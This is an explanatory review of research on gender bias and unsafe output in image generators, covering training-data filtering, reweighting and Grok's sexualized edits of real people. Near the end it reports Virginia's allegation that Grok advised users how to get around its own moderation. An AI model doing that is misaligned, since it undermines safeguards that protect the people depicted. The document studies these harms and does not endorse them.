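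Alvero and colleagues found that faces generated by newer Midjourney and OpenAI models were closer to photographs in attractiveness according to automated scores, but human raters didn't see the same trend. They couldn't determine what caused the change in the scores because training data, tuning, filtering and architecture all change with each release.

Measured bias also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Seshadri and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, 65% of the attorneys it generated were women with the prompt "A photo of an attorney at work", but only 9% with "A portrait photo of an attorney". Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, found that adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. A single figure for the share of men or women in a job therefore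 reflects the prompt as much as the model. It may also not match what users notice. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, found that standard bias measures agreed only partly with people's ratings of images from five generators.

A company can also change the skew after training, without changing the model, by rewriting users' prompts. The output of such a product is weak evidence of what is in its training data. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025), DALL-E 3 drew more women than men for 28 of 30 prompts, most of which were occupations. Women made up 82% of its surgeons, while 98% of SDXL's surgeons were men. OpenAI's software had rewritten the DALL-E 3 prompts, for instance by turning "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic.

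### How well the data predicts the skew

Girrbach and colleagues made the largest comparison so far of training data and output, using the gender labels they had given to people in LAION-400M. They started with 3,710 words that can describe a person, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner".

1. For each word, they found all the captions that contain it and kept those whose image shows only women or only men. The share of these images that show women is the word's skew in the data. They set aside words with fewer than 100 occurrences.
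2. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with "A picture of a [word]" and aimed for 100 usable images per word from each model, 742,000 in total. An image was usable if it showed exactly one person whose gender an AI model could label.
3. They compared the share of women in the generated images with the share in the data.

The correlation was 0.80 for both models. To express how much of the skew the data predicts, the researchers fitted a straight line. If $D_c$ is the share of women in the training images for word $c$, $G_c$ the share in the generated images and $\bar G$ the average of $G_c$ over all words, the line predicts $\hat G_c=a+bD_c$, and

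$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c (G_c-\hat G_c)^2}{\sum_c (G_c-\bar G)^2}.$$

$R^2$ is 1 if every word lies exactly on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average. For Stable Diffusion it was 0.64 and 0.63, so the data predicts about 63% of the variation between words. That is a lot for a measure as crude as counting which words appear with which people. A curved line improved the fit by only one to three percentage points. Some of the remaining variation may come from indirect links, since a word that rarely appears with people can pick up a gender from other words it often appears with.

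Girrbach and colleagues summarize this by writing that the data predicts 60–70% of gender bias. This is easy to misread, because $R^2$ measures how closely the words follow a straight line relating the training data to the outputs, not how large the skew is. Suppose women make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the training images for engineers, journalists and dietitians, and 10%, 50% and 90% of the generated ones. $R^2$ is 1, yet the model has doubled the imbalance for engineers and dietitians. $R^2$ would also be 1 if the model had generated 10%, 30% and 50%, with the share of women 20 percentage points lower than in the training images for every job.

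The fit doesn't prove that the training data caused the skew either. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, not LAION-400M, so the researchers had to assume that the two are alike. That assumption is reasonable, but if it holds, almost any large collection of English web images might predict the skew about as well. One of the AI models that helped label the training images also labelled the generated ones, so mistakes common to both sets of labels could have raised the correlation a little. As in the country experiment, some of the skew could also come from CLIP's text encoder, whose training data isn't public.

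The researchers' results for CLIP itself avoid the last problem, because no second, private dataset could explain them. The researchers tested versions of CLIP that another group had trained on LAION-400M, the same data the researchers had labelled. For each word, they measured whether its vector lay closer to pictures of women or of men. The correlation between this measure and the data was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on which pictures they used.

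The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White. Despite its weaknesses, the country experiment provides more informative evidence on ethnicity.

### Does the model make the skew worse?

Seshadri and colleagues directly compared the gender skew in the training data and in generated images. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 500 images for each combination of 62 occupations and four prompts that didn't mention gender. For each occupation, they also randomly selected 500 training pairs of images and captions in which the caption named the occupation. The skew was on average 12.57 percentage points larger in the generated images than in the training data, measured with the formula for bias amplification given earlier.

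The training captions differ from the prompts in ways that affect whether the model seems to exaggerate bias. About 60% of the captions contain explicit gender information, and people seem to add it mostly when the gender is unexpected. Captions specified the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Suppose that a dataset shows 100 female and 900 male mechanics, so that 10% are women. Removing the captions that specify gender leaves 32 women and 630 men, and the share of women falls to about 5%. A model that learned what a plain "mechanic" looks like from the remaining captions would draw about 5% women, and it would seem to amplify the bias when compared with the full dataset's 10%.

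Some words also mean something different in a short prompt than in a caption. Captions with "president" often refer to the head of a company or a club, whereas Stable Diffusion generated images of the leader of a country, often the United States.

The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts. They left out captions with gender words, used a language model to find the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt, or did both.

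| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest to the prompt, without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure understates amplification because some captions, such as "female engineer", specify gender, and the generated images matched the specified gender 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is more informative and still small.

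There is strong evidence that most of the apparent amplification came from comparing dissimilar texts, but it is less clear whether any real amplification remains. After the closest matching, 1.11 points remained with the prompt "A photo of the face of a...", which could be chance, and 8.72 points remained with "A portrait photo of a...". The averages also miss some large changes because they exclude occupations in which the majority switched from one gender to the other, which don't fit the researchers' definition of amplification.

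The explanation matters more to researchers than to users, who mostly type short prompts without gender words and get the more skewed pictures whatever the cause. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use, which would address the mismatch in the training data itself.

Later papers don't always take the correction into account. Smith and colleagues, for instance, illustrate amplification with engineers, 10% of whom are women in the generated images and 25% in the training images, but don't mention the matched comparison. Others measure amplification differently. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* measures it relative to the US workforce, so a model that faithfully copied a skewed dataset would count as amplifying bias.

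### Settings that change the skew

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, avoided the caption problem by training small diffusion models on data with a known skew. One dataset consists of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit has its own colour, which appears behind it in, say, 90% of that digit's training images. The only prompt is the digit, so captions and prompts can't differ. If more than 90% of the generated digits have the matching colour, the model has amplified the skew.

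Whether the model amplified the skew in its training data depended on the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the program exaggerates the effect of the prompt. The same model produced a smaller skew than the training data at low values and a larger one at high values. The researchers found a similar link between guidance and skew with a dataset of faces in which nearly all the young people are women and nearly all the old people are men. This is good evidence that real amplification exists, at least in small models. Guidance could also account for some of the amplification that Seshadri and colleagues couldn't explain, though nobody has checked.

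The number of denoising steps also affected the skew. With the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men from Stable Diffusion 2.1 rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the researchers increased the number of steps. Image quality, as scored by a model of human preferences, stopped improving well before the skew stopped growing, so a developer could use fewer steps with little loss of quality. Roos and colleagues suspect that the small numerical errors from taking few steps occasionally push a picture towards a rarer result.

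They didn't estimate the share of male lawyers in the training data because of the difficulties that Seshadri and colleagues had described. The lawyer result therefore shows that settings change the skew, but it doesn't show that the model amplifies it. The result may also be an extreme case, since the wording "portrait photo" produced by far the fewest female attorneys in the earlier tests. Changing the settings isn't much of a remedy, because even the best of them gives 19 men for every woman. Settings also complicate comparisons between studies, because two groups using different settings can get different results from the same model and prompt.

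### Larger datasets and racial labels

Hateful captions became slightly more common as LAION's datasets grew. In 2024, Birhane and colleagues then tested whether models trained on the larger dataset are also more biased, comparing CLIP models trained on LAION-400M with others trained on LAION's set of 2 billion image-text pairs. According to Girrbach and colleagues' summary of the study, the larger dataset led to more bias and could amplify harmful stereotypes, such as labelling Black and Latino men as "criminal".

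This is only indirect evidence about image generators. The test has CLIP choose a label for a photograph of a man, whereas a generator produces an image from a word. A model that too often labels Black men as criminals won't necessarily depict criminals as Black, because that also depends on how strongly it associates the word with other groups. The association could reach a generator through its text encoder, but Stable Diffusion 1.x uses OpenAI's version of CLIP, which was trained on different data.

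It's also hard to blame the dataset's size, since LAION had loosened its CLIP filter for the larger dataset. Girrbach and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of CLIP models by Al Sahili and colleagues that suggests the composition of the data matters more than its scale. To separate the effects of size and composition in image generators, someone would have to train one generator on the larger dataset and another on a random sample of it, keep everything else the same, and compare the people they depict as criminals.

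## Experiments in filtering and rebalancing training data

Audits and correlations cannot show whether the training data causes a generator's faults, because the model itself could also be responsible. A better test is to train the same model twice, changing only the data, and compare the pictures. Training from scratch is expensive, so there are few such experiments, and most use models much smaller than commercial ones.

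### A filter that removed more women than men

For DALL-E 2, its 2022 generator, OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of a training set of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures.

1. The developers defined each category and collected a few hundred examples of pictures that did and didn't belong to it.
2. They trained a classifier on the examples and improved it in rounds. To reduce false alarms, people labelled pictures that the classifier had flagged. To reduce misses, they labelled pictures that resembled known misses.
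3. They ran the classifier on the whole dataset at a strict setting, because they preferred losing harmless pictures to keeping bad ones. A developer can teach a model new things later, they reasoned, but can hardly make it forget.

The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures didn't violate OpenAI's content policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with identical settings, one on the filtered data and the other on the unfiltered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit content when prompted for it, but it also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men.

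The filters processed only images, so OpenAI used the captions to measure the filters' side effects. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" became 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggests that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased against pictures of women.

If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined uses to about 48%. That seems too small a shift to explain the CEO pictures. The filter may have removed a larger share of the pictures of women relevant to that prompt, or chance may have played a part. OpenAI doesn't say how many pictures it compared.

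### What reweighting can restore

OpenAI then gave each remaining picture a weight. A weight of 2 doubles a picture's influence on training, as if the dataset contained it twice. To set the weights, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}.$$

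Take a dataset with 100 pictures of men and 100 of women, and a filter that removes half of the women's. Women now make up a third of the data. If the classifier can tell only whether a picture shows a man or a woman, the weights are

$$w_{\text{woman}}=\frac{1/2}{1/3}=1.5,\qquad w_{\text{man}}=\frac{1/2}{2/3}=0.75.$$

Each picture of a woman counts twice as much as one of a man, so the 50 pictures of women have the same total weight as the 100 pictures of men.

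Reweighting restores the ratio of women to men but can't restore the variety that filtering removed. If 20 of the original women were swimmers and the filter removed all of them, the reweighted data still has no female swimmers, and the model sees the remaining 50 women twice as often. Repeating pictures in this way may also encourage the model to copy them. OpenAI examined training pictures that its early models had reproduced almost exactly and found that all of them had many near-duplicates in the data.

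The classifier has to be fairly crude, because one that learned the filter's exact rule would give every surviving picture the same weight and so change nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognize broad kinds of pictures but not predict exactly which ones the filter would reject.

After further training with the weights, the filtered GLIDE model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples. In the weighted data, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values, one slightly lower and the other slightly higher. (OpenAI's post lists the words and the figures in inconsistent order, so it's unclear which is which.)

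These percentages describe words in the training captions. For the generated pictures, OpenAI reports only a general improvement, without counts. The reweighting aimed to match the unfiltered dataset, which had already led to pictures of more male than female CEOs. It largely reversed the imbalance that the filter had added, but OpenAI didn't try to correct the earlier bias.

### A looser filter for DALL-E 3

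OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says that, for its next generator, the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particular kinds, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. This left more training data and reduced the bias against generating women, who were overrepresented among the images the broad filters removed.

OpenAI published no comparison with a version of DALL-E 3 trained under the stricter filters, so the benefit of loosening them is plausible but unmeasured. An early version tended to draw people who were white, young and female, so women were no longer underrepresented. But it could still produce sexual images, and some harmless prompts led to suggestive ones, especially of women. Because the data filter was looser, the other safeguards had to block more of these images.

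### Rebalancing beyond the original mix

A developer could also choose weights that make the data more balanced than the web. For engineers, the obvious calculation gives the wrong weight. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images that Seshadri and colleagues examined, so a weight of 3 for each woman would bring the total to 50%. Among images with no gender word in the caption, however, only 10% of the engineers looked female. The same weight would raise that share to

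$$\frac{3\times10}{3\times10+90}=25\%.$$

A user who types "engineer" without specifying gender might therefore still get three men for every woman. Balancing the plain captions would require giving each woman in them a weight of 9, which would reduce variety further.

Recent work has mostly avoided this problem. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) lists data rebalancing among the existing remedies for bias, but objects that training-based remedies need access to the data or the weights and often require costly retraining, which makes them hard to apply to closed or finished models. A developer training a new model has that access, so the objection matters mainly to outsiders. Brack and colleagues (2025) instead altered the gender distribution in the training captions. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) cites their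 work as a follow-up to that of Seshadri and colleagues.

Synthetic pictures could fill gaps in training data that weights can't. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, tried this for classifiers such as those that recognize hair colour. In some face datasets, most blond people are women, so a classifier can learn to confuse hair colour with gender. They trained image generators further on real pictures of each group, then generated equal numbers of pictures for every group. They trained the classifier on these synthetic pictures first and then on real ones. The results were comparable to those of leading methods for reducing bias, and better when the original data was severely skewed.

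This result is encouraging, but a classifier only has to recognize blond men, while a generator trained on synthetic pictures may also copy their style and stereotypes. If the generator that made those pictures shows every female engineer at a desk, adding a thousand more of its pictures would balance the numbers of male and female engineers but strengthen the stereotype.

### Varying the share of unsafe images

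Friedrich and colleagues ran the most careful experiment on inappropriate content. They trained a generator with 1.2 billion parameters on 7.94 million pictures, of which the classifier LlavaGuard had labelled 1.2% as unsafe. They then trained the same model on versions of the dataset that differed in size or in the share of unsafe pictures. To reach shares of 5% and 9.6% at full size, they included unsafe pictures more than once.

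Each model received 10,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were safe and 9,000 were meant to elicit unsafe content. The table shows the percentage of generated pictures that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share of training data | All prompts | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0% | 16.6 | 1.2 | 18.3 |
| 8 million | 1.2% | 20.6 | 0.9 | 22.8 |
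| 8 million | 5% | 25.5 | 1.0 | 28.2 |
| 8 million | 9.6% | 26.4 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5 | 0.6 | 23.8 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2 | 1.5 | 29.0 |

Unsafe training pictures clearly caused some of the unsafe output. All four classifiers that the researchers tried showed a similar pattern, and a second training run gave nearly the same rates. The share of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output after training on the large dataset and 26.2% after training on the small one.

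But filtering had a modest effect. Removing every picture that LlavaGuard had flagged in the original dataset lowered the unsafe rate by about a fifth. Friedrich and colleagues write that filtering removes about 35% of the risk on unsafe prompts, but they measure that reduction from the version with 5% unsafe pictures, which they had created by repeating unsafe pictures.

In case LlavaGuard had missed many unsafe pictures, the researchers kept only those that all four classifiers considered safe, but the rate of unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. Training on 1.5 million real photographs from the web instead of AI-generated pictures, again without any that LlavaGuard had flagged, gave a rate of 23.1%. Replacing the text encoder with the safety-trained Safe-CLIP lowered the rate for the model trained on filtered AI-generated pictures to 9.6%. Most of the remaining unsafe output probably comes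 from the model combining harmless things. For example, a generator that has learned to draw knives, people and red liquid can draw a stabbing without having been trained on a picture of one.

Filtering helped most with nudity and sexual content. For hate and self-harm, the researchers found no significant relationship with the share of unsafe training pictures. This difference makes sense because nudity has to look a certain way, while humiliation depends on how ordinary people and objects relate to one another.

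The results for safe prompts are less certain. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that unsafe training data makes no difference to harmless use, but each model's result rests on 1,000 pictures, of which 5 to 15 were unsafe. A real difference of half a percentage point would be easy to miss, and it would affect many users of a popular generator. Some I2P prompts also avoid offensive words but still tend to produce offensive pictures, so they don't fit neatly into either the safe or the unsafe group.

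The researchers found no loss of quality from filtering, as measured by FID, CLIPScore and a model of human preferences. Yousaf and colleagues have since cast doubt on whether FID and CLIPScore can show that a generator works as well as before. Still, a filter that removes 1.2% of the data is unlikely to reduce quality much.

Further training weakened the benefit of filtering. Developers commonly finish a generator by training it on a small set of attractive pictures. When Friedrich and colleagues did this with a set that all four classifiers rated entirely safe, the unsafe rate of the fully filtered model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The other full-size models worsened by less, which reduced the filtered model's advantage but didn't eliminate it. The researchers suspect that the extra training made pictures more realistic and their unsafe content easier to recognize.

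### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a much larger but less controlled experiment. Stability AI filtered its training data with LAION's NSFW classifier, which scores pictures from 0 to 1, and set a strict cut-off of 0.1. Fortune (2022) reports that the company's founder explained the filtering to users by saying the company had to choose between preventing images of children and preventing pornography.

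The filter removed many harmless pictures of people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) admits that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people and says that the company made the filter less aggressive. Stability AI's model card, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, gives the new cut-off as 0.98. At that setting, the filter removed only images that the classifier rated as almost certainly inappropriate, whereas it had previously removed almost anything suspicious.

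Schramowski and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 1.4 with and without safe latent diffusion, their method of steering the model at run time. The table gives the percentage of pictures flagged. The steered I2P results use the maximum setting.

| Prompts | Version 1.4 | Version 1.4, steered | Version 2.0 | Version 2.0, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual content | 35 | 6 | 29 | 5 |
| I2P, all categories | 39 | 9 | 40 | 10 |
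| "[country] body" | 36 | 9 | 12 | 6 |

On every row, steering the older, unfiltered model worked better than filtering the data. The data filter made no difference across I2P as a whole, as expected from a filter that targeted only sexual images. For harassment, the rate rose from 34% to 40%.

The small improvement on I2P's sexual prompts is more surprising, because nudity fell by about two thirds in the country test. But that test counted only exposed genitals, whereas the I2P figures include everything Q16 flagged, with or without nudity. The filter may have reduced nudity on I2P by more than the table suggests.

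The comparison can't isolate the effect of the filter because version 2.0 also has a new text encoder, trained on unfiltered data. This encoder could have made the filter look less effective by still linking harmless words to sex, or more effective by interpreting I2P's prompts less well than the old encoder, for which users had written them.

### Removing images of children

A generator can produce new child sexual abuse images even if images like those found in LAION-5B are removed from its training data, because it can combine adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children. Child safety organisations therefore recommend removing children from any training set that contains adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether this would work.

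The researchers couldn't lawfully or ethically test the filter on CSAM, so they chose a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. If a model trained without images of children can still draw one with glasses, the filter has failed to prevent the combination.

Finding the pictures with children was already difficult. The researchers compared more than 20 automatic methods. The best one detected 94% of the pictures with children in one dataset, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without any. About 7% of the pictures in that dataset show children. If the share is the same in LAION-2B-en, the best method would miss nearly 10 million pictures with children.

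The researchers then trained models of the Stable Diffusion 1.x design on two datasets, one with 2.3 million pictures and one with 34.3 million, each with and without the filter. The filter removed about 27% of each dataset. Human raters found that models trained on the filtered data produced children with glasses less often, but a persistent user needed only a few more attempts to get one. Creţu and colleagues call the protection limited for a closed model, which users can reach only through a company's service.

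The researchers found that filtering doesn't protect open models, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further and restore most of what the filter removed. Better detection wouldn't solve this. As an example of a perfectly filtered concept, they used a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model couldn't draw the character from any prompt they tried, but it could after further training.

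The cartoon result is more favourable to closed models because prompts alone never produced the character. A perfect filter might therefore protect a closed model well. But a child resembles an adult far more than a new cartoon character resembles anything in the training data, so a model might still be able to generate images of children.

The filter is meant to stop the model from drawing children at all, which also prevents legitimate uses such as family scenes and illustrations for children's books. It affected related subjects too. With the larger dataset, which contains only pictures with faces, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, and its women and mothers looked more like paintings than photographs. Mothers looked older with both datasets. A less aggressive filter avoided some of these effects but caused others. A standard measure of image quality mostly showed no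 significant change, so a developer who relied on it would have missed such side effects.

Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that children with glasses may be easier or harder to generate than CSAM. Their models are also small, and they expect the filter to be less effective on a larger dataset because more pictures of children would slip through. They tested the filter alone, while a company would normally combine it with other safeguards. Developers have to remove known CSAM from the data whatever the effect on the model, so these results give no reason to leave it in.

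### Removing unsafe material or keeping some of it

Researchers disagree about how much other unsafe material to remove. Rando and colleagues argue that carefully selecting the training data is probably much more effective against unsafe use than any filter on the output. After finding CSAM in LAION-5B, Thiel called on everyone who had built training sets from it to delete or clean them, and on platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, according to PBS. Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing inappropriate content entirely, because a model trained without it can't recognize and avoid it. None of them argues for keeping CSAM, so the disagreement is about legal material such as adult nudity and violence.

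Rando and colleagues proposed their claim as a design principle without testing it, and later experiments support it only partly. Filtering the training data lowered the unsafe rate by about a fifth in Friedrich and colleagues' main comparison, while OpenAI's moderation tool caught 69% of violent pictures and 30% of sexual ones in the test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues. The two studies used different models and prompts, but their results make it doubtful that selecting the data always works better than filtering the output. Data selection is probably more durable, because undoing it takes further training.

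Filtering out most sexual images evidently didn't make steering less effective. In Schramowski and colleagues' tests on I2P's sexual prompts, steering reduced the share of flagged pictures from 29% to 5% on the filtered version 2.0, and from 35% to 6% on the unfiltered version 1.4. The case for keeping unsafe material rests on the claim that steering depends on it, and these results count against a strong version of that claim. However, the filter was imperfect and the text encoder was trained on unfiltered data, so the model may still have learned enough about sexual content for steering to work. A better test would be to steer the models that Friedrich and colleagues trained without any flagged pictures, which they have released to researchers.

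When DALL-E 3's output classifier detects a sexually suggestive picture, OpenAI's software generates the picture again and uses a separate classifier to steer the process away from such content. A developer could train such a steering classifier on explicit pictures without including them in the generator's training data.

A stronger reason to keep some of the material is that a model also learns harmless things from unsafe pictures. A photograph of a rifle on a beach also contains sand, shadows and perspective. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that learns from such pictures but stores the unwanted concept in a detachable part of the network. During training, software splits a caption such as "a dark assault rifle resting on sand" into "an assault rifle", which goes to the detachable part, and "a dark object resting on sand", which goes to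 the part that stays. The developer removes the detachable part before anyone uses the model.

The researchers tested this on CC12M with 11 restricted categories. Six covered weapons, protected characters and children, and the other five were harmless subjects added to see whether the method works for any concept. About 38% of the pictures fell into a restricted category. The researchers compared how often each model produced a restricted concept on request and how well it followed detailed harmless prompts.

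| Training | Restricted concept produced | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 29.06% | 84.21 |
| Unrestricted pictures only | 0.11% | 79.30 |
| All pictures, with a detachable part | 1.63% | 82.31 |

Removing the pictures from the data was the safest option, but it lowered the score by almost five points. The detachable design recovered about three fifths of that loss, but a restricted concept appeared in roughly one of every 60 pictures instead of one in 900. In a smaller experiment, the researchers treated dogs as safe and everything else as unsafe, then asked for dogs made of materials such as bronze, which were common only in the unsafe pictures. The model trained on dogs alone did worst, and the detachable design recovered more than half of the difference.

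Friedrich and colleagues found no such loss, but they removed 1.2% of their data rather than 38%. The loss probably depends on how much data is removed and how much useful content it contains. A narrow filter for explicit pornography may cause very little loss, while removing every picture with a weapon or a child causes a lot.

Removal also worked far better here than in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because it's easier to remove a rifle or a cartoon character from a dataset than violence or humiliation, which a model can produce by combining harmless elements. The detachable design would have the same difficulty, and developers must list the restricted concepts before training begins. Sundara Rajan and colleagues present it as a supplement to concept erasure and filters on finished models, which developers would still need for any concepts they hadn't thought to list.

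## Evidence from image generators in public use

The models in training experiments are small, and hardly anyone uses them outside research. A commercial product has millions of users, a company that decides which requests to allow, and several safeguards that work together. By observing a product, researchers can learn what users ask for when they write their own prompts, and what gets past the safeguards as the company has set them.

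The drawback is that outsiders see very little of the system. They usually don't know the training data, the filters' settings, how many requests the product refused or how many pictures it made. If they find a thousand offensive pictures, they can't tell whether that is one in ten or one in a million. Companies can also change a product suddenly or keep researchers out. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the social network X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into AI-generated sexual images on the site.

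### Grok and photographs of real people

Grok is a chatbot available on X and through its own app and website. Its developer, xAI, became part of Elon Musk's SpaceX in February 2026 and now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter photographs of real people. They could have Grok remove someone's clothes, put the person in a bikini or change the pose to a sexual one. Users could do this to other people's pictures by tagging Grok's account in a reply, according to Oregon's later complaint, cited in Silverman's (2026) *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*.

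The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected roughly 500 posts addressed to Grok. Nearly three quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. That share depends on how the researcher found the posts, so it can't be used to estimate the total number of such requests.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, had a random sample. It drew 20,000 images from the 4.6 million or so that Grok posted publicly on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the main count, which was 12,995 sexualized images. Of these, 101 appeared to show children. The group then scaled both numbers up to the full set:

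$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000}\times4.62\text{ million}\approx3.0\text{ million},\qquad \frac{101}{20{,}000}\times4.62\text{ million}\approx23{,}300.$$

The first estimate has a sampling error of only about 1%. The second is based on only 101 images, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, even if the group classified every image correctly. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). But 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and some sexualized pictures of children may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

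A separate analysis by The New York Times (2026) supports the overall scale. The newspaper used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images that Grok had posted in the first week of January, and reporters checked a selection by hand. It estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, or 41% of its output. The nonprofit estimated almost two million such images of women in 11 days. Its higher overall share, 65%, also includes men and children.

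The definition of "sexualized" matters more than sampling error. The nonprofit counted photorealistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as explicit ones, so the three million images are not all nudes. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that the nonprofit also didn't assess whether the people shown had consented. Some users presumably edited pictures of themselves. But the estimate leaves out all images people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

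This is a random sample, which tests with I2P and similar benchmarks lack. But it doesn't show how often a harmless request leads to an offensive picture, because most of these users probably got what they asked for. Refused requests left no picture, so nobody outside the company can work out how often the safeguards worked.

### Why the training data mattered less

Grok needed no unusual training data to show real people in bikinis. Any capable generator has learned what people look like in swimwear, and one that can edit photographs can apply that knowledge to a stranger's portrait. Removing pornography from the training set might make nude pictures less convincing, but it would not prevent bikini edits.

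Classifiers that look only at the finished image wouldn't have helped much with those pictures either. A picture of a woman in a bikini is harmless in a holiday advertisement. The harm here came from using a real person's photograph without her agreement, and the finished picture doesn't show whether she agreed. But the company knows when a user has started from a photograph and asked for less clothing, so it can refuse all such requests without judging how explicit each result is. Whether Grok produced these images therefore depended mainly on what the company chose to permit.

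For explicit images of children, the training data could matter more. Vergnolle mentions unproven accusations that xAI trained Grok on CSAM, but a generator can produce such images without training on any.

### What the company changed

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press report. On 9 January the company restricted Grok's image feature to paying users. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on its platform from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal.

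These measures seem to have reduced the number of images but not stopped them. In late January, a group of US attorneys general wrote to xAI to demand assurances that the safeguards would last. Announcing the letter, the Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) said the new limits appeared to have reduced the volume. But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the separate Grok app could still undress people in photographs. Removal was also slow, with 29% of the images of children in the nonprofit's sample still public on X on 15 January.

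When Reuters journalists tested Grok again in February, it still produced sexualized images of people, even when the user said the person hadn't consented, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). The new limits therefore had gaps, but a handful of successful requests is too few to measure how large they were. A second random sample of Grok's posts, drawn in the same way after 14 January, would have been a much better test of the changes on X.

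### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue over these images. The City of Baltimore (2026) had sued xAI in March. Both states rely on consumer protection law, so their cases depend largely on whether the companies misled people about Grok's safety. Barmann (2026) reports in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* that Virginia is asking for $2,500 per wilful violation.

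The states allege that the companies left out safeguards to attract users, and point to the marketing of a "spicy mode" for sexual content. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked protections the state considers standard in the industry, including adequate testing before release, filters on prompts and pictures, and evaluation by outsiders. Virginia alleges that limiting the feature to subscribers in January let the company profit from the images without preventing them. Virginia's investigators also tested Grok and report that its moderation was inconsistent and that the chatbot advised users on how to get around it.

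In a statement quoted by Silverman, SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that it does not tolerate sexual content involving minors or explicit pictures of real people without their consent. It blamed users who deliberately broke its terms of service and worked hard to defeat its safeguards. It said that it had promptly tightened those safeguards, that classifiers screen every prompt before generation and every picture afterwards, and that it reports offenders to the police.

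The company's reply only partly contradicts the allegations. It describes the filters in the present tense, while much of Oregon's case concerns the launch. The company's claim that users defeated its safeguards is harder to reconcile with the first weeks, when people made bikini pictures in public with short, plain requests. The claim may better explain the explicit images of children, since those were much rarer. The company's records of blocked and allowed requests could settle whether users defeated the safeguards, and the court cases may make some of those records public.

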